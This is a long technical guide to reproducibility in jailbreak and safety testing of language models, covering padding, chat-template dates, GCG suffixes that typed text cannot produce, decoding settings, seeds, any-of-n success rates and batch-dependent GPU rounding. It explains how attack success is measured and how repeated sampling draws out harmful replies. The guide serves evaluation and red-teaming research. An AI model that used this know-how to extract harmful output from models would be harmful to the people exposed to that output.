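Prompts in a batch must have equal lengths, so the tokenizer fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. If a batch contains prompts of 42 and 45 tokens, the shorter one needs three padding tokens, which belong on the left for generation. Both rows then end with the assistant header, and `generate()` reads the logits for the first reply token from that final position.

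When a batch is padded on the right, the row for a shorter prompt ends in a padding token. `generate()` reads the logits at that final position, so the reply starts from the wrong place. The longest prompt has no padding and is unaffected. Short prompts therefore get poor replies in a batch but normal ones when run alone. Llama's padding token makes this mistake easy to make, because its name refers to right padding in fine-tuning.

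The attention mask contains 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding. As a quick check, its last column should contain only ones. Before version 5, `apply_chat_template` returned only token IDs by default, so an old script may pass no mask to `generate()`. Since version 5, it returns the IDs and the mask together, according to Hugging Face.

Even with padding on the correct side, a prompt can get a different reply in a batch than it would alone. *AdversariaLLM* compared batches of prompts of unequal length with greedy generation of one prompt at a time, and counted how many tokens matched before the replies diverged. With the standard `generate()`, the average was 7.5 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.45 for zephyr_7b_r2d2, a model trained to resist attacks. With AdversariaLLM's own batching code, those averages rose to about 53 and 110, but the average for Phi-3-mini fell from 54.5 to 45.6.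 The team considers the differences too large to come from rounding alone, but its comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Running prompts one at a time avoids padding but is slower.

With `truncation=True`, the tokenizer shortens any prompt that exceeds the maximum length in its settings. By default it cuts from the end, where the assistant header and often the harmful request are. *AdversariaLLM* found that these settings can be wrong. The conversion script sets the context length to 8,192 tokens for Llama 3 and 131,072 for Llama 3.1. If a copy of Llama 3.1 had the Llama 3 value, a 9,000-token prompt would lose its last 808 tokens. The model might then respond to a long harmless preamble, and the judge would record no compliance. To avoid this, a tester can leave truncation off and stop the run if a prompt is too long.

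The following code builds a batch for Llama 3.2 and checks for these faults. It allows for replies of up to 512 tokens.

```python
tokenizer.padding_side = "left"
batch = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
    [[{"role": "user", "content": p}] for p in prompts],
    add_generation_prompt=True,
    date_string="26 Jul 2024",     # a fixed date, see below
    tokenize=True, return_dict=True,
    padding=True, truncation=False, return_tensors="pt",
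)
ids, mask = batch["input_ids"], batch["attention_mask"]

assert mask[:, -1].all()                              # padding on the left
for row, m in zip(ids, mask):
    real = row[m.bool()].tolist()
    assert real.count(128000) == 1                    # one start marker
    assert real[-4:] == [128006, 78191, 128007, 271]  # assistant header
    assert len(real) + 512 <= model.config.max_position_embeddings

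print("stop tokens:", model.generation_config.eos_token_id)
```

### Templates that insert today's date

In the table, token 1627 stands for the "26" in "26 Jul 2024". If the template inserts the current date, that token changes the next day, and the same script sends a different prompt. Changing one token can shift every logit that follows. If "I" and "Sure" have almost equal logits, that shift could turn a refusal into compliance.

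*chat template.jinja*, a copy of the Llama 3.2 template in a fine-tuned model's repository, adds a date to the prompt. It uses the variable `date_string` if the script passes it. Otherwise it calls `strftime_now`, which returns the current date. If the software running the template doesn't provide that function, the template uses 26 Jul 2024.

In the thread that rstaruch started, a member of Meta's Llama organization wrote that the date is today's unless the user overrides it, but another user kept getting 26 July 2024 in November. The fallback probably explains the discrepancy. An upgrade that adds `strftime_now` would replace that user's fixed date with one that changes each day, even if the template stayed the same.

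The date in a prompt can also depend on the machine's time zone, because Hugging Face defines `strftime_now` as equivalent to Python's `datetime.now()`, which uses local time. Laboratories in California and Germany that start the same script at the same moment can therefore send different dates. *hf chat template*, the documentation of a Rust library for these templates, describes the same behaviour and a fixed-clock option for repeatable tests.

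For Llama 3.2, passing `date_string` to `apply_chat_template` fixes the date, because the function forwards any extra argument to the template. The Meta member suggested writing the date into the system message instead, but the template puts its own date line before that message, so the prompt would contain two dates.

The gpt-oss template that Carrigan revised calls `strftime_now` directly and has no variable for the date. The tester has to edit the template:

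```python
call = 'strftime_now("%Y-%m-%d")'
assert call in tokenizer.chat_template
tokenizer.chat_template = tokenizer.chat_template.replace(call, '"2026-10-07"')
```

The edited template is now part of the test, so another team needs a copy of it to reproduce the test. The token IDs that *AdversariaLLM* stores include those from the template, so a team can decode them to find the date an old run used, even if nobody recorded it separately.

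### Token sequences that no text can produce

Attacks such as GCG edit the token IDs of the suffix they add to a request, so they can arrive at sequences that no typed text would produce. Several sequences of IDs can decode to the same text, but the tokenizer turns that text into only one of them. For example, "table" might be one token, or "tab" followed by "le". If an attack finds the two-token version and someone types the result, the tokenizer produces the single token, so the model gets a different input and the attack may fail.

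Earlier tools checked for this problem by decoding the suffix, tokenizing it again and comparing the IDs. That test misses changes at the edges of the suffix. Suppose the request ends with "a real person" and the suffix begins with the token "ally". Each part passes on its own, but in the complete prompt the tokenizer may merge "person" and "ally" into "personally".

The same can happen where the suffix meets the template. Llama 2's instruction markers are ordinary text, so a suffix can merge with the marker that follows it. Llama 3's markers are special tokens that don't merge with text. But the template in the older conversion script strips spaces and line breaks from both ends of each message, so a suffix that ends with a space would lose it.

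*AdversariaLLM* tokenizes the whole conversation at once and checks the full sequence. In a test on 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs, this filter rejected 56.4%, while nanoGCG, an existing implementation, rejected 54.7%. The difference, reported as 2% in the paper, is 1.7 percentage points, or about 12,750 candidates. If the new filter also rejects everything that nanoGCG did, about 3.8% of the candidates that passed the older check were unreachable. The effect varied widely across runs. The new filter made a difference in 94% of them, and in some cases it removed up to 15% of the candidates.

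The effect on the attack success rate (ASR) is harder to interpret. The team reports that, with the same weights, data and attack algorithm, its tokenization corrections together gave an ASR up to 28% higher than baseline implementations on some models. These corrections include the filter and fixes for misaligned whitespace and end-of-turn tokens, and the team doesn't report what each contributed. For the comparison behind the figure, the team ran GCG against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on HarmBench's non-copyright requests. They counted a request as broken if the prompt from any step of the search so far had succeeded, which gives a higher ASR than testing only the final prompt.

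The paper's text doesn't specify whether the 28% is relative or in percentage points. From a baseline ASR of 50%, a 28% relative increase would give 64% and a 28-point increase would give 78%. Either way, the faulty tokenization made the model look safer than it was.

Whether an unreachable token sequence counts as a successful attack depends on what the attacker can do. A user of a hosted chat service can send only text, so they can't submit the sequence. Someone who has downloaded the weights can pass the token IDs directly to the model, so the attack works for them. A study that includes such sequences should therefore report that they require direct access to the token input.

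To find them, a tester can decode the user's part of the attack into text, put the text in a message, apply the template and tokenizer to the whole conversation, and compare the resulting IDs with those from the search. If the tester stores both the text and the IDs, another team can repeat this comparison before replaying the attack.

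## Decoding settings, seeds and the number of samples

Once the model has the right tokens, `generate()` produces the reply. Its settings can come from the script, the checkpoint or the library, so the same call can decode greedily with one model and sample with another.

### Where `generate()` gets its settings

According to Hugging Face's reference page *Generation*, arguments passed directly to `generate()` take priority. A `GenerationConfig` object comes next, if the script passes one. Otherwise, Transformers uses the `generation_config.json` file from the model's repository or, if there is none, the model's main configuration. Library defaults fill any field that is still empty.

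| Setting | What it does | Library default |
|---|---|---|
| `do_sample` | Turns sampling on; otherwise decoding is greedy | Off |
| `temperature` | Divides the logits before the softmax | 1.0 |
| `top_k` | Keeps only the k most probable tokens | 50 |
| `top_p` | Keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p | 1.0 (keeps all) |
| `repetition_penalty` | Lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared | 1.0 (no penalty) |
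| `eos_token_id` | Lists the tokens that end the reply | None |
| `max_new_tokens` | Limits the reply's length, not counting the prompt | None; the older `max_length` applies |

A test meant to be greedy can end up sampling if the script relies on the default settings. If the checkpoint's `generation_config.json` contains `do_sample: true` and `temperature: 0.6`, a script that calls `model.generate(**batch)` samples at temperature 0.6, and Transformers prints no warning because the settings don't conflict. The script has to pass `do_sample=False` to prevent this. Setting the temperature to 0 instead doesn't work, because the softmax divides by the temperature, and Transformers raises an error if a script combines a temperature of 0 with sampling.

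The reverse mistake is to pass `temperature=0.7` and forget `do_sample=True`. If the checkpoint doesn't turn sampling on, decoding stays greedy and the temperature has no effect. Transformers warns about this conflict, but the warning is easy to miss in a long log.

A misspelled argument can also go unnoticed, because `GenerationConfig.from_pretrained` ignores arguments it doesn't recognize. If `do_sample` is misspelled, the checkpoint's value stays in place. With `return_unused_kwargs=True`, the method returns the ignored arguments. It also has its own `revision` argument, which defaults to `main` and should be set to the same commit hash as the model.

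"Temperature 1" doesn't fully specify the sampling either, because Transformers still keeps only the 50 most probable tokens unless the script changes `top_k`. Filters like this can remove the tokens that begin a compliant reply. In the earlier example, "I" had a probability of 70.5% at temperature 1, "Sure" 25.9% and "Here" 3.5%. A `top_p` of 0.9 removes "Here" and leaves "Sure" with 26.9%. A `top_p` of 0.7 removes both, so the reply always begins with "I" even though sampling is on.

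The repetition penalty can change a greedy reply as well. Transformers divides a token's positive logit by the penalty if the token has already appeared in the prompt or the reply. Suppose the request begins with "I", the penalty is 1.3 and the logits are again 5.0 for "I" and 4.0 for "Sure". The logit of "I" falls to 5.0 / 1.3 = 3.85, and greedy decoding now picks "Sure".

Other programs have different defaults. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.generate.generation_module.config* turns `do_sample` on by default but sets the temperature to 0. Modular, like Transformers, uses the user's values first, then the checkpoint's and then its own. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran two of their models in Ollama, a program for running models locally, at its default temperature of 0.8, with a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.9 and a repetition penalty of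 1.1. Someone who repeated that test in Transformers and copied only the temperature would sample from different probabilities.

The following code avoids inherited values by replacing the checkpoint's generation settings altogether:

```python
from transformers import GenerationConfig

common = dict(
    num_beams=1,                 # no beam search
    repetition_penalty=1.0,      # no penalty
    max_new_tokens=512,
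    eos_token_id=model.generation_config.eos_token_id,  # keep stop tokens
    pad_token_id=tokenizer.pad_token_id,
)
greedy = GenerationConfig(do_sample=False, **common)
sampled = GenerationConfig(do_sample=True, temperature=1.0,
                           top_p=1.0, top_k=0, **common)  # 0 = no top-k limit

print("checkpoint settings:", model.generation_config)
model.generation_config = greedy      # or sampled
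output = model.generate(**batch)
```

The printed line shows the developer's recommended values. A test of the model as users will run it should set them explicitly.

### Reply length

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the number of generated tokens could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. This applied to an older scoring method that counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrases from a list of refusals. For example, if a reply begins "Sure, here is an article" and the model declines only at the 60th token, the attack counts as a success with a 50-token limit but a failure with a 512-token limit.

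A judge that looks for harmful content can instead miss it, since a short limit may cut the reply off before that content appears. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the limit at 512 tokens and introduced a scoring method that is less sensitive to the limit.

Their token limit is now common but not universal. Zhang and colleagues also used it, but *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) used limits of 300 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 500 for GPT-4.1-mini. The research toolkit LM-Polygraph sets a default of 100 in its `lm_polygraph.utils.generation_parameters` module.

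Older scripts may set `max_length`, which counts the prompt as well as the reply, so longer prompts get lower reply limits. With a `max_length` of 600, a plain 42-token request leaves 558 tokens for the reply, but a 500-token attack prompt leaves only 100. A tester can detect both problems by counting the replies that reached the limit without a stop token.

### What a seed fixes

A seed sets the starting state of a random number generator, which then produces a fixed sequence of numbers. Sampling uses these numbers to choose tokens. Two runs with the same seed give the same reply only if they use the same random number and the same token probabilities at each step.

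The batch affects which numbers each prompt gets. In this simplified example, two prompts get replies of three tokens each, and r1 to r6 are the generator's first six numbers:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt at a time | r1, r2, r3 | r4, r5, r6 |
| Both in one batch | r1, r3, r5 | r2, r4, r6 |

Only A's first token and B's last token use the same random number in both cases. Even when prompts run one at a time, B's random numbers depend on the length of A's reply. If a script sets the seed only once, at the start, removing a prompt, reordering the prompts or resuming after a crash can change every later reply.

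Setting a new seed before each reply avoids this:

```python
from transformers import set_seed

set_seed(100_000 * sample_number + prompt_id)
```

Each prompt should have a permanent ID that doesn't change when someone filters the list. The script has to generate one reply at a time, because all replies in a batch share one random number generator.

Even with the same seed, a small change in the probabilities can change which token is sampled. One simple way to sample is to divide the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens and pick the one whose part contains the random number. If "I" covers 0 to 0.705 and "Sure" covers the next part, a draw of 0.702 picks "I". If rounding lowers the logit of "I" by one BF16 step, from 5.0 to 4.96875, its probability falls to 0.699 and the same draw picks "Sure". PyTorch's sampling routine differs in detail, but small changes in probability can have the same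 effect.

Greedy decoding is sensitive to rounding mainly where the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Sampling can be sensitive at any step where several tokens have a non-negligible probability, so a sampled test with a fixed seed is less repeatable across machines than it may seem.

A reported seed can also be ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues list a seed of 0 for their main test and say they kept the other decoding settings when they sampled 100 replies per request. If they had reset the generator to that seed before every call, the 100 replies to a request should have been nearly identical. The replies varied, so the listed seed isn't enough to regenerate any particular one.

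### How often verdicts change across seeds

*The Instability of Safety*, first published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, measured how sampling affects refusals. It tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests with no attack text added, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 replies. A judge labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

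The study counted a request as flipped if its five labels at one temperature were not all the same.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% | 19.4% |

These rates are higher than the share of verdicts that would change between two runs. If one of the five labels differs from the others, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and with three labels at most 8 of the 10 can. A flip rate of 7.8% therefore means that 3.1 to 6.2% of verdicts would change between two runs, and a rate of 19.4% means that about 8 to 15% would. The first range overlaps with the 1.0 to 4.3% that Zhang and colleagues measured under greedy decoding with only two labels.

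The partial compliance label accounts for many of the flips. Across all 20 combinations of seed and temperature, 24.9% of requests flipped on average. The average fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

The mix of requests also affects how often labels flip. One analysis called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By that definition, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. A test without copyright requests would probably have fewer flips.

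The judge causes some of the flips. The flip rates in the table are based on labels from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and so could label identical replies differently. The study checked this on requests whose five greedy replies were identical byte for byte, since any flip among those must come from the judge.

For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests (0.2%). For Qwen 2.5, it did so for 9 of 154 (5.8%), so at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. The true number could be much higher, since the judge alone would flip about 51 requests if the 5.8% rate applied to all 876. This check wasn't possible for the other two models, so the 7.8% average includes an unknown number of flips that came from the judge rather than from changes in the models' answers.

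The rise with temperature is more convincing. Llama had almost no measured judge noise at temperature 0, yet its flip rate rose the most. With a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 0, single replies also became less representative of the rest as temperature rose. For Llama 3.1 8B, one reply matched the majority label of all five seeds 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.

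The study's headline figure is that, pooled across all four temperatures, the label for a single reply matches the majority label from 20 replies 92.5% of the time. The same judge assigned all the labels, so this figure measures consistency rather than accuracy, although the study calls the majority label the ground truth.

The study's conclusion recommends at least three samples per prompt, which raises the pooled agreement to 95%. The revised version adds that one sample is enough under greedy decoding and three at temperature 0.3, but that higher temperatures need more. At temperature 1, three samples match the five-seed majority only 94.8% of the time.

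This advice suits a test of what a model usually does, but not a search for rare harmful replies, because a majority label discards them. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, three samples have a refusing majority with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%, so repeated tests would nearly always label the request as refused even though the model complies 10% of the time.

### The average rate and the any-of-n rate

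The same request looks much less safe to a user who can ask again. If the model refuses 90% of the time and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one compliance in ten samples is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In general, for a compliance probability p and n samples, it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Compliance per reply | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | over 99.9% |
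| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The average rate is the share of all replies that comply. The any-of-n rate is the share of requests that get at least one compliant reply in n tries. Papers may call either one the ASR. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of complying each time it gets any request, and another always complies with 10% of requests and never with the rest. Both have an average rate of 10%, but their any-of-10 rates are 65% and 10%.

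Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ran Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful requests with 49 decoding configurations, taking 49 samples per request with each configuration. The average compliance rate stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one compliant response in 49 samples rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. Higher temperatures made compliance less likely for many requests but raised its probability from almost zero to a small value for others, and 49 samples are often enough to get a compliant response at that small probability.

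Comparing one attack's success rate over many replies with another's success rate on a single reply can make the first attack look better. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which a method that varies the decoding settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first method had 392 replies per request to choose from, while GCG had one. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per reply gives at least one success 98% of the time. An attack therefore needs a baseline that uses the unmodified request and the same number of attempts.

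A team that keeps the labels of all its samples can calculate the any-of-n rate for every smaller n. If c of N replies to a request complied, the estimated chance that n of them include a compliance is

1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n replies from N. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a request that the model refused under greedy decoding but complied with in 3 of 16 samples. For five attempts, the estimate is 1 − 1,287 / 4,368, or about 71%.

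### When greedy decoding is the wrong test

Greedy decoding suits debugging, replays of a published attack and comparisons between two software versions. Mazeika and colleagues assumed it for efficiency. Greedy decoding is the wrong choice for measuring how often users will get harmful replies, or whether they can get one by asking repeatedly.

In the earlier example, greedy decoding misses the quarter of sampled replies that begin with "Sure". It can also overstate compliance. If "I" and "Sorry" each had a probability of 30% and "Sure" had 40%, the greedy reply would always start with "Sure", although most sampled replies would begin with a refusal.

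Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a greedy test can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any attack and, for each request, compared one greedy reply with 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
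|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same greedy score but differ by ten percentage points after repeated sampling.

The result depends more on the judge as n grows. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 at random, 10,000 samples would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues found large differences between judges with only 100 samples per request. They sent Llama 2 50 unmodified requests, all of which it had refused in a single-reply test. Checking for refusal phrases found at least one success for 100% of the requests, a trained classifier for 80% and a language model judge for 50%. An informal manual review put the share at about 42%. Someone should read the flagged replies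 before reporting an any-of-n rate for large n.

Sampling 10,000 replies per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper method for open weights. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then sample from the altered model and correct for the change:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h(x) · p(x) / q(x)

Here k is the number of samples, and h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model gives the reply probability p(x), and the altered model gives it q(x). A harmful reply that is 100 times as likely in the altered model as in the original counts as one hundredth of a reply. The team reports that it can estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that level of risk, 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful replies.

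## Why greedy decoding can give different text from the same weights

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, but the same weights and token IDs can still give a different reply when the prompt runs in a different batch. The batch can affect the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and because the GPU rounds its results, a different order can slightly change the logits.

### The order of addition

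In exact arithmetic, the order of a sum doesn't matter, but in BF16 it does. BF16 values between 256 and 512 lie 2 apart, so 257 has no exact representation. It falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for such cases rounds it to 256. The same three numbers then have two different sums:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

More precise formats produce smaller errors of the same kind. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, includes a program that adds four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the program produced 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

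The gap between neighbouring values depends on how many bits a format uses for the fraction, and it widens as the numbers grow. Between 16 and 32, where the logits of likely tokens often fall, the gaps are:

| Format | Fraction bits | Gap between neighbouring values |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.125 |
| FP16 | 10 | about 0.016 |
| FP32 | 23 | about 0.000002 |

The 256 example exaggerates the rounding in a matrix multiplication. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), matrix kernels for 16-bit formats usually keep the running total in FP32 and round it afterwards. Some GPUs also round intermediate totals to 16 bits, which PyTorch allows for BF16 by default.

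Rounding the final total to BF16 can still magnify a tiny difference. Suppose two orders of addition give FP32 totals of 20.062498 and 20.062502. The BF16 values on either side are 20.000 and 20.125, and their midpoint is 20.0625. The first total rounds down and the second rounds up, so a difference of 0.000004 becomes 0.125. This can happen in any layer, and later layers then receive different inputs.

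### How rounding decides a near-tie

Rounding can decide the reply when two tokens have almost equal logits (a near-tie). With logits of 20.125 for "I" and 20.000 for "Sure", greedy decoding picks "I". If a different order of addition lowers the first logit by one BF16 step and raises the second by one, greedy decoding picks "Sure".

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two BF16 runs of the same question. In the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The logit difference in the first run was ln(49.75 / 43.91) = 0.125, which is the spacing between adjacent BF16 values from 16 to 32. In the second run, the difference was almost zero, and the model wrote "have" instead of "know".

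Exact ties also occur. In a log from Google's Gemma 4 12B, which atbolsh posted on the Hugging Face Hub in *Bug Report*, "I" and "The" have the same logit, 27.25, as the first word of a reply. A change of one step in either logit would determine which word greedy decoding picks.

Once one token differs, the two texts can separate completely, even if no other near-tie occurs.

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured this separation in the keys and values, the intermediate results that attention stores for each token. They compared a prompt running in a batch with a reference run whose order of addition was fixed. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the difference stayed small and flat until the first changed token, then jumped by a factor of 41 for the keys and 44 for the values.

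Yuan and colleagues suggest that rounding errors accumulate over long replies. Chu and colleagues found no such growth before the first changed token in any of their five models. Long replies probably diverge more often because each token is another chance for a near-tie. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, a 100-token reply would stay the same 61% of the time and a 1,000-token reply less than 1% of the time.

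### Why identical runs normally repeat

Thinking Machines argues that a common explanation for changing replies, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, misses the main cause. It quotes Yuan and colleagues, who attribute the order of addition to thread scheduling. The order in which cores finish matters for an atomic add, in which each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready.

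The company's argument starts with a short program that multiplies the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. All the results match bit for bit. The multiplication involves both rounding and many cores working in parallel, so those two factors alone don't make results vary.

The results match because the kernel adds the numbers in the same order each time. A model's forward pass, which computes logits from tokens, typically contains no atomic adds, whose order can vary between runs. With enough rows to process, each core can complete its own sums. When a kernel divides a sum among cores, it can combine the partial sums in a fixed order. *LLM-42* (2026) also reports that forward-pass kernels don't use atomic adds.

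The forward pass therefore normally repeats exactly when the machine, software and inputs are identical. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each test sequence alone twice, and no predicted token changed in any valid run. The backward pass, which computes the gradients that attacks such as GCG need, may not repeat exactly because common attention kernels use atomic adds there.

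Two runs have identical input only if their batches are identical too. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including that one, by the same matrix. The results for the shared row differed by up to 1,669.25. The error is far bigger than in a language model because large positive and negative products nearly cancel in this example. But each version gives the same answer every time it runs, so the difference comes from the batch size. According to its documentation, PyTorch doesn't guarantee that a batched multiplication matches separate ones bit for bit.

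On a hosted service, the number of other users' requests determines the batch size. Users can therefore see replies to the same prompt change for no visible reason, even when the server's calculations are fully repeatable for a given batch.

A local tester controls the batches, so rerunning the same list of prompts in the same batches on the same setup should give the same text. Editing the list can change the replies even to prompts that nobody edited. With a batch size of 32, for example, 100 prompts make three full batches and one of 4. Deleting the first prompt shrinks the last batch to 3, which may change the replies in that batch. The other batches each gain a new prompt, which may change how much padding they need.

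### Why kernels change the order of addition

A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for a prompt doesn't depend on how many other prompts it processes at the same time. Kernels for operations that treat each number separately are normally batch-invariant. Three operations in a language model involve long sums, and their standard kernels often aren't batch-invariant.

**Normalization.** Many models use RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by the square root of the mean of its squared values. This requires a sum over thousands of numbers. With many tokens to process, each GPU core can sum one token's numbers from start to finish. With only a few tokens, most cores would be idle, so a fast kernel may divide each sum among several cores. For eight numbers, the two methods are:

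One core: ((((((a + b) + c) + d) + e) + f) + g) + h

Two cores: (((a + b) + c) + d) + (((e + f) + g) + h)

Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products along a dimension called K. A kernel usually divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, which would leave some cores of a large GPU idle. A split-K kernel therefore divides each sum along K among several cores and adds their partial sums.

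When the model generates text, each prompt in the batch contributes one row per step, so the batch size sets the number of rows in the matrix. The batch size can also change which hardware instruction is used, because instructions built for large tiles waste most of their work on a small batch. At a batch size of 1, the fastest kernels often don't use the GPU's dedicated matrix units. *CoRun* (2026) lists tile size, the number of partitions and the assignment of work to groups of threads among the choices that can change with the batch.

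The text of the other prompts doesn't enter these sums. Most matrix kernels also give a row the same result at any position in the batch if the batch size stays the same. *LLM-42* calls this position invariance. One exception is stream-K, a method that divides the sums differently for different tiles. If all kernels are position-invariant, replacing the other prompts with different ones of the same length should leave a reply unchanged.

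Attention adds up information from all the earlier tokens. During generation, each prompt has only one new token, so a small batch gives the GPU little to do in parallel. To create more parallel work, a split-KV kernel divides the earlier tokens' keys and values among several cores. With 1,000 earlier tokens, it might use four parts of 250 for a small batch and two parts of 500 for a larger one. A batch-invariant version fixes the part size instead. With a size of 256, for example, the parts are 256, 256, 256 and 232 tokens whatever the batch size.

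The cache of earlier keys and values can also change the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. With 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four blocks, and the sums are split in different places.

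*The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that generation in FP16 gave different tokens with the cache than without it, although each setting gave the same tokens when repeated on the same hardware. The paper used a comparison in FP32 to trace the difference to the order of accumulation. A tester who sets `use_cache=False` to save memory can therefore get different text from the same prompt.

### One prompt, 1,000 completions

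Thinking Machines tested the combined effect on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. It generated 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long. The completions included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 completions had the same first 102 tokens, including the date of Feynman's birth. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 must have diverged from each other at later tokens, since no full text appeared more than 78 times.

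*BlockLock* measures agreement as the share of pairs with identical text. By that measure, agreement was at most 7.7%, because each completion could match no more than 77 of the other 999. Comparing only the first 100 tokens would have shown perfect agreement.

With batch-invariant kernels, which are somewhat slower, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence that the batch caused the differences, since the prompt and greedy decoding stayed the same. The experiment covers only one harmless prompt and one model, so the number 80 does not generalize to others.

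### How often a batch changes a token

Chu and colleagues counted changed tokens in five models on two mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark. They stopped counting at the first difference in each reply, because later tokens belong to different texts. Between 0.3 and 1.3% of tokens changed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 0.32 to 0.51%, depending on the benchmark.

In four of the models, the alternative token was always among the three most likely, as expected if the top tokens were nearly tied. In the fifth, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, about 10% of the alternative tokens ranked below the top 50, which rounding in a near-tie doesn't readily explain.

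Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the effect of precision on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model. They compared the predictions for each sequence alone with those in a batch of 32, for 32,640 tokens in total:

| Format | Typical change in the lead of the top token | Changed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.084 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.011 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000012 | 0 |

The smallest change in the lead was exactly 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These ratios are 2³ and 2¹³, which match the number of fraction bits each format lacks compared with the next: BF16 has 3 fewer than FP16, and FP16 has 13 fewer than FP32. In another FP16 run, only 4.3% of tokens had a lead below 0.05, but they included all 62 tokens that changed.

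FP32 greatly reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 math problems with 12 combinations of batch size, GPU model and number of GPUs. Replies diverged on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. These figures include the effect of changing the hardware, so they overstate the effect of batch size alone.

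A batch can also leave the results unchanged by accident. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B in BF16. Sequences of 512 tokens had the same leads whether run alone or in batches of 8, 16 or 32. At 384 tokens, a batch of 32 changed nothing, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the lead for about 54% of tokens. At 256 tokens, all three batch sizes changed the lead for more than half of the tokens.

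A tester who tried only the 512-token sequences would wrongly conclude that batching has no effect. The lengths at which no effect appears depend on the model, GPU and kernel library, so they can't be assumed safe for other tests.

### Batches of prompts with unequal lengths

Even padding on the correct side can change the rounding. Suppose a 42-token prompt gets three padding tokens on the left and the attention kernel works in blocks of 32. The padding reduces the number of prompt tokens in the first block from 32 to 29. The mask removes the padding from the result, but the kernel still sums the remaining numbers in different groups.

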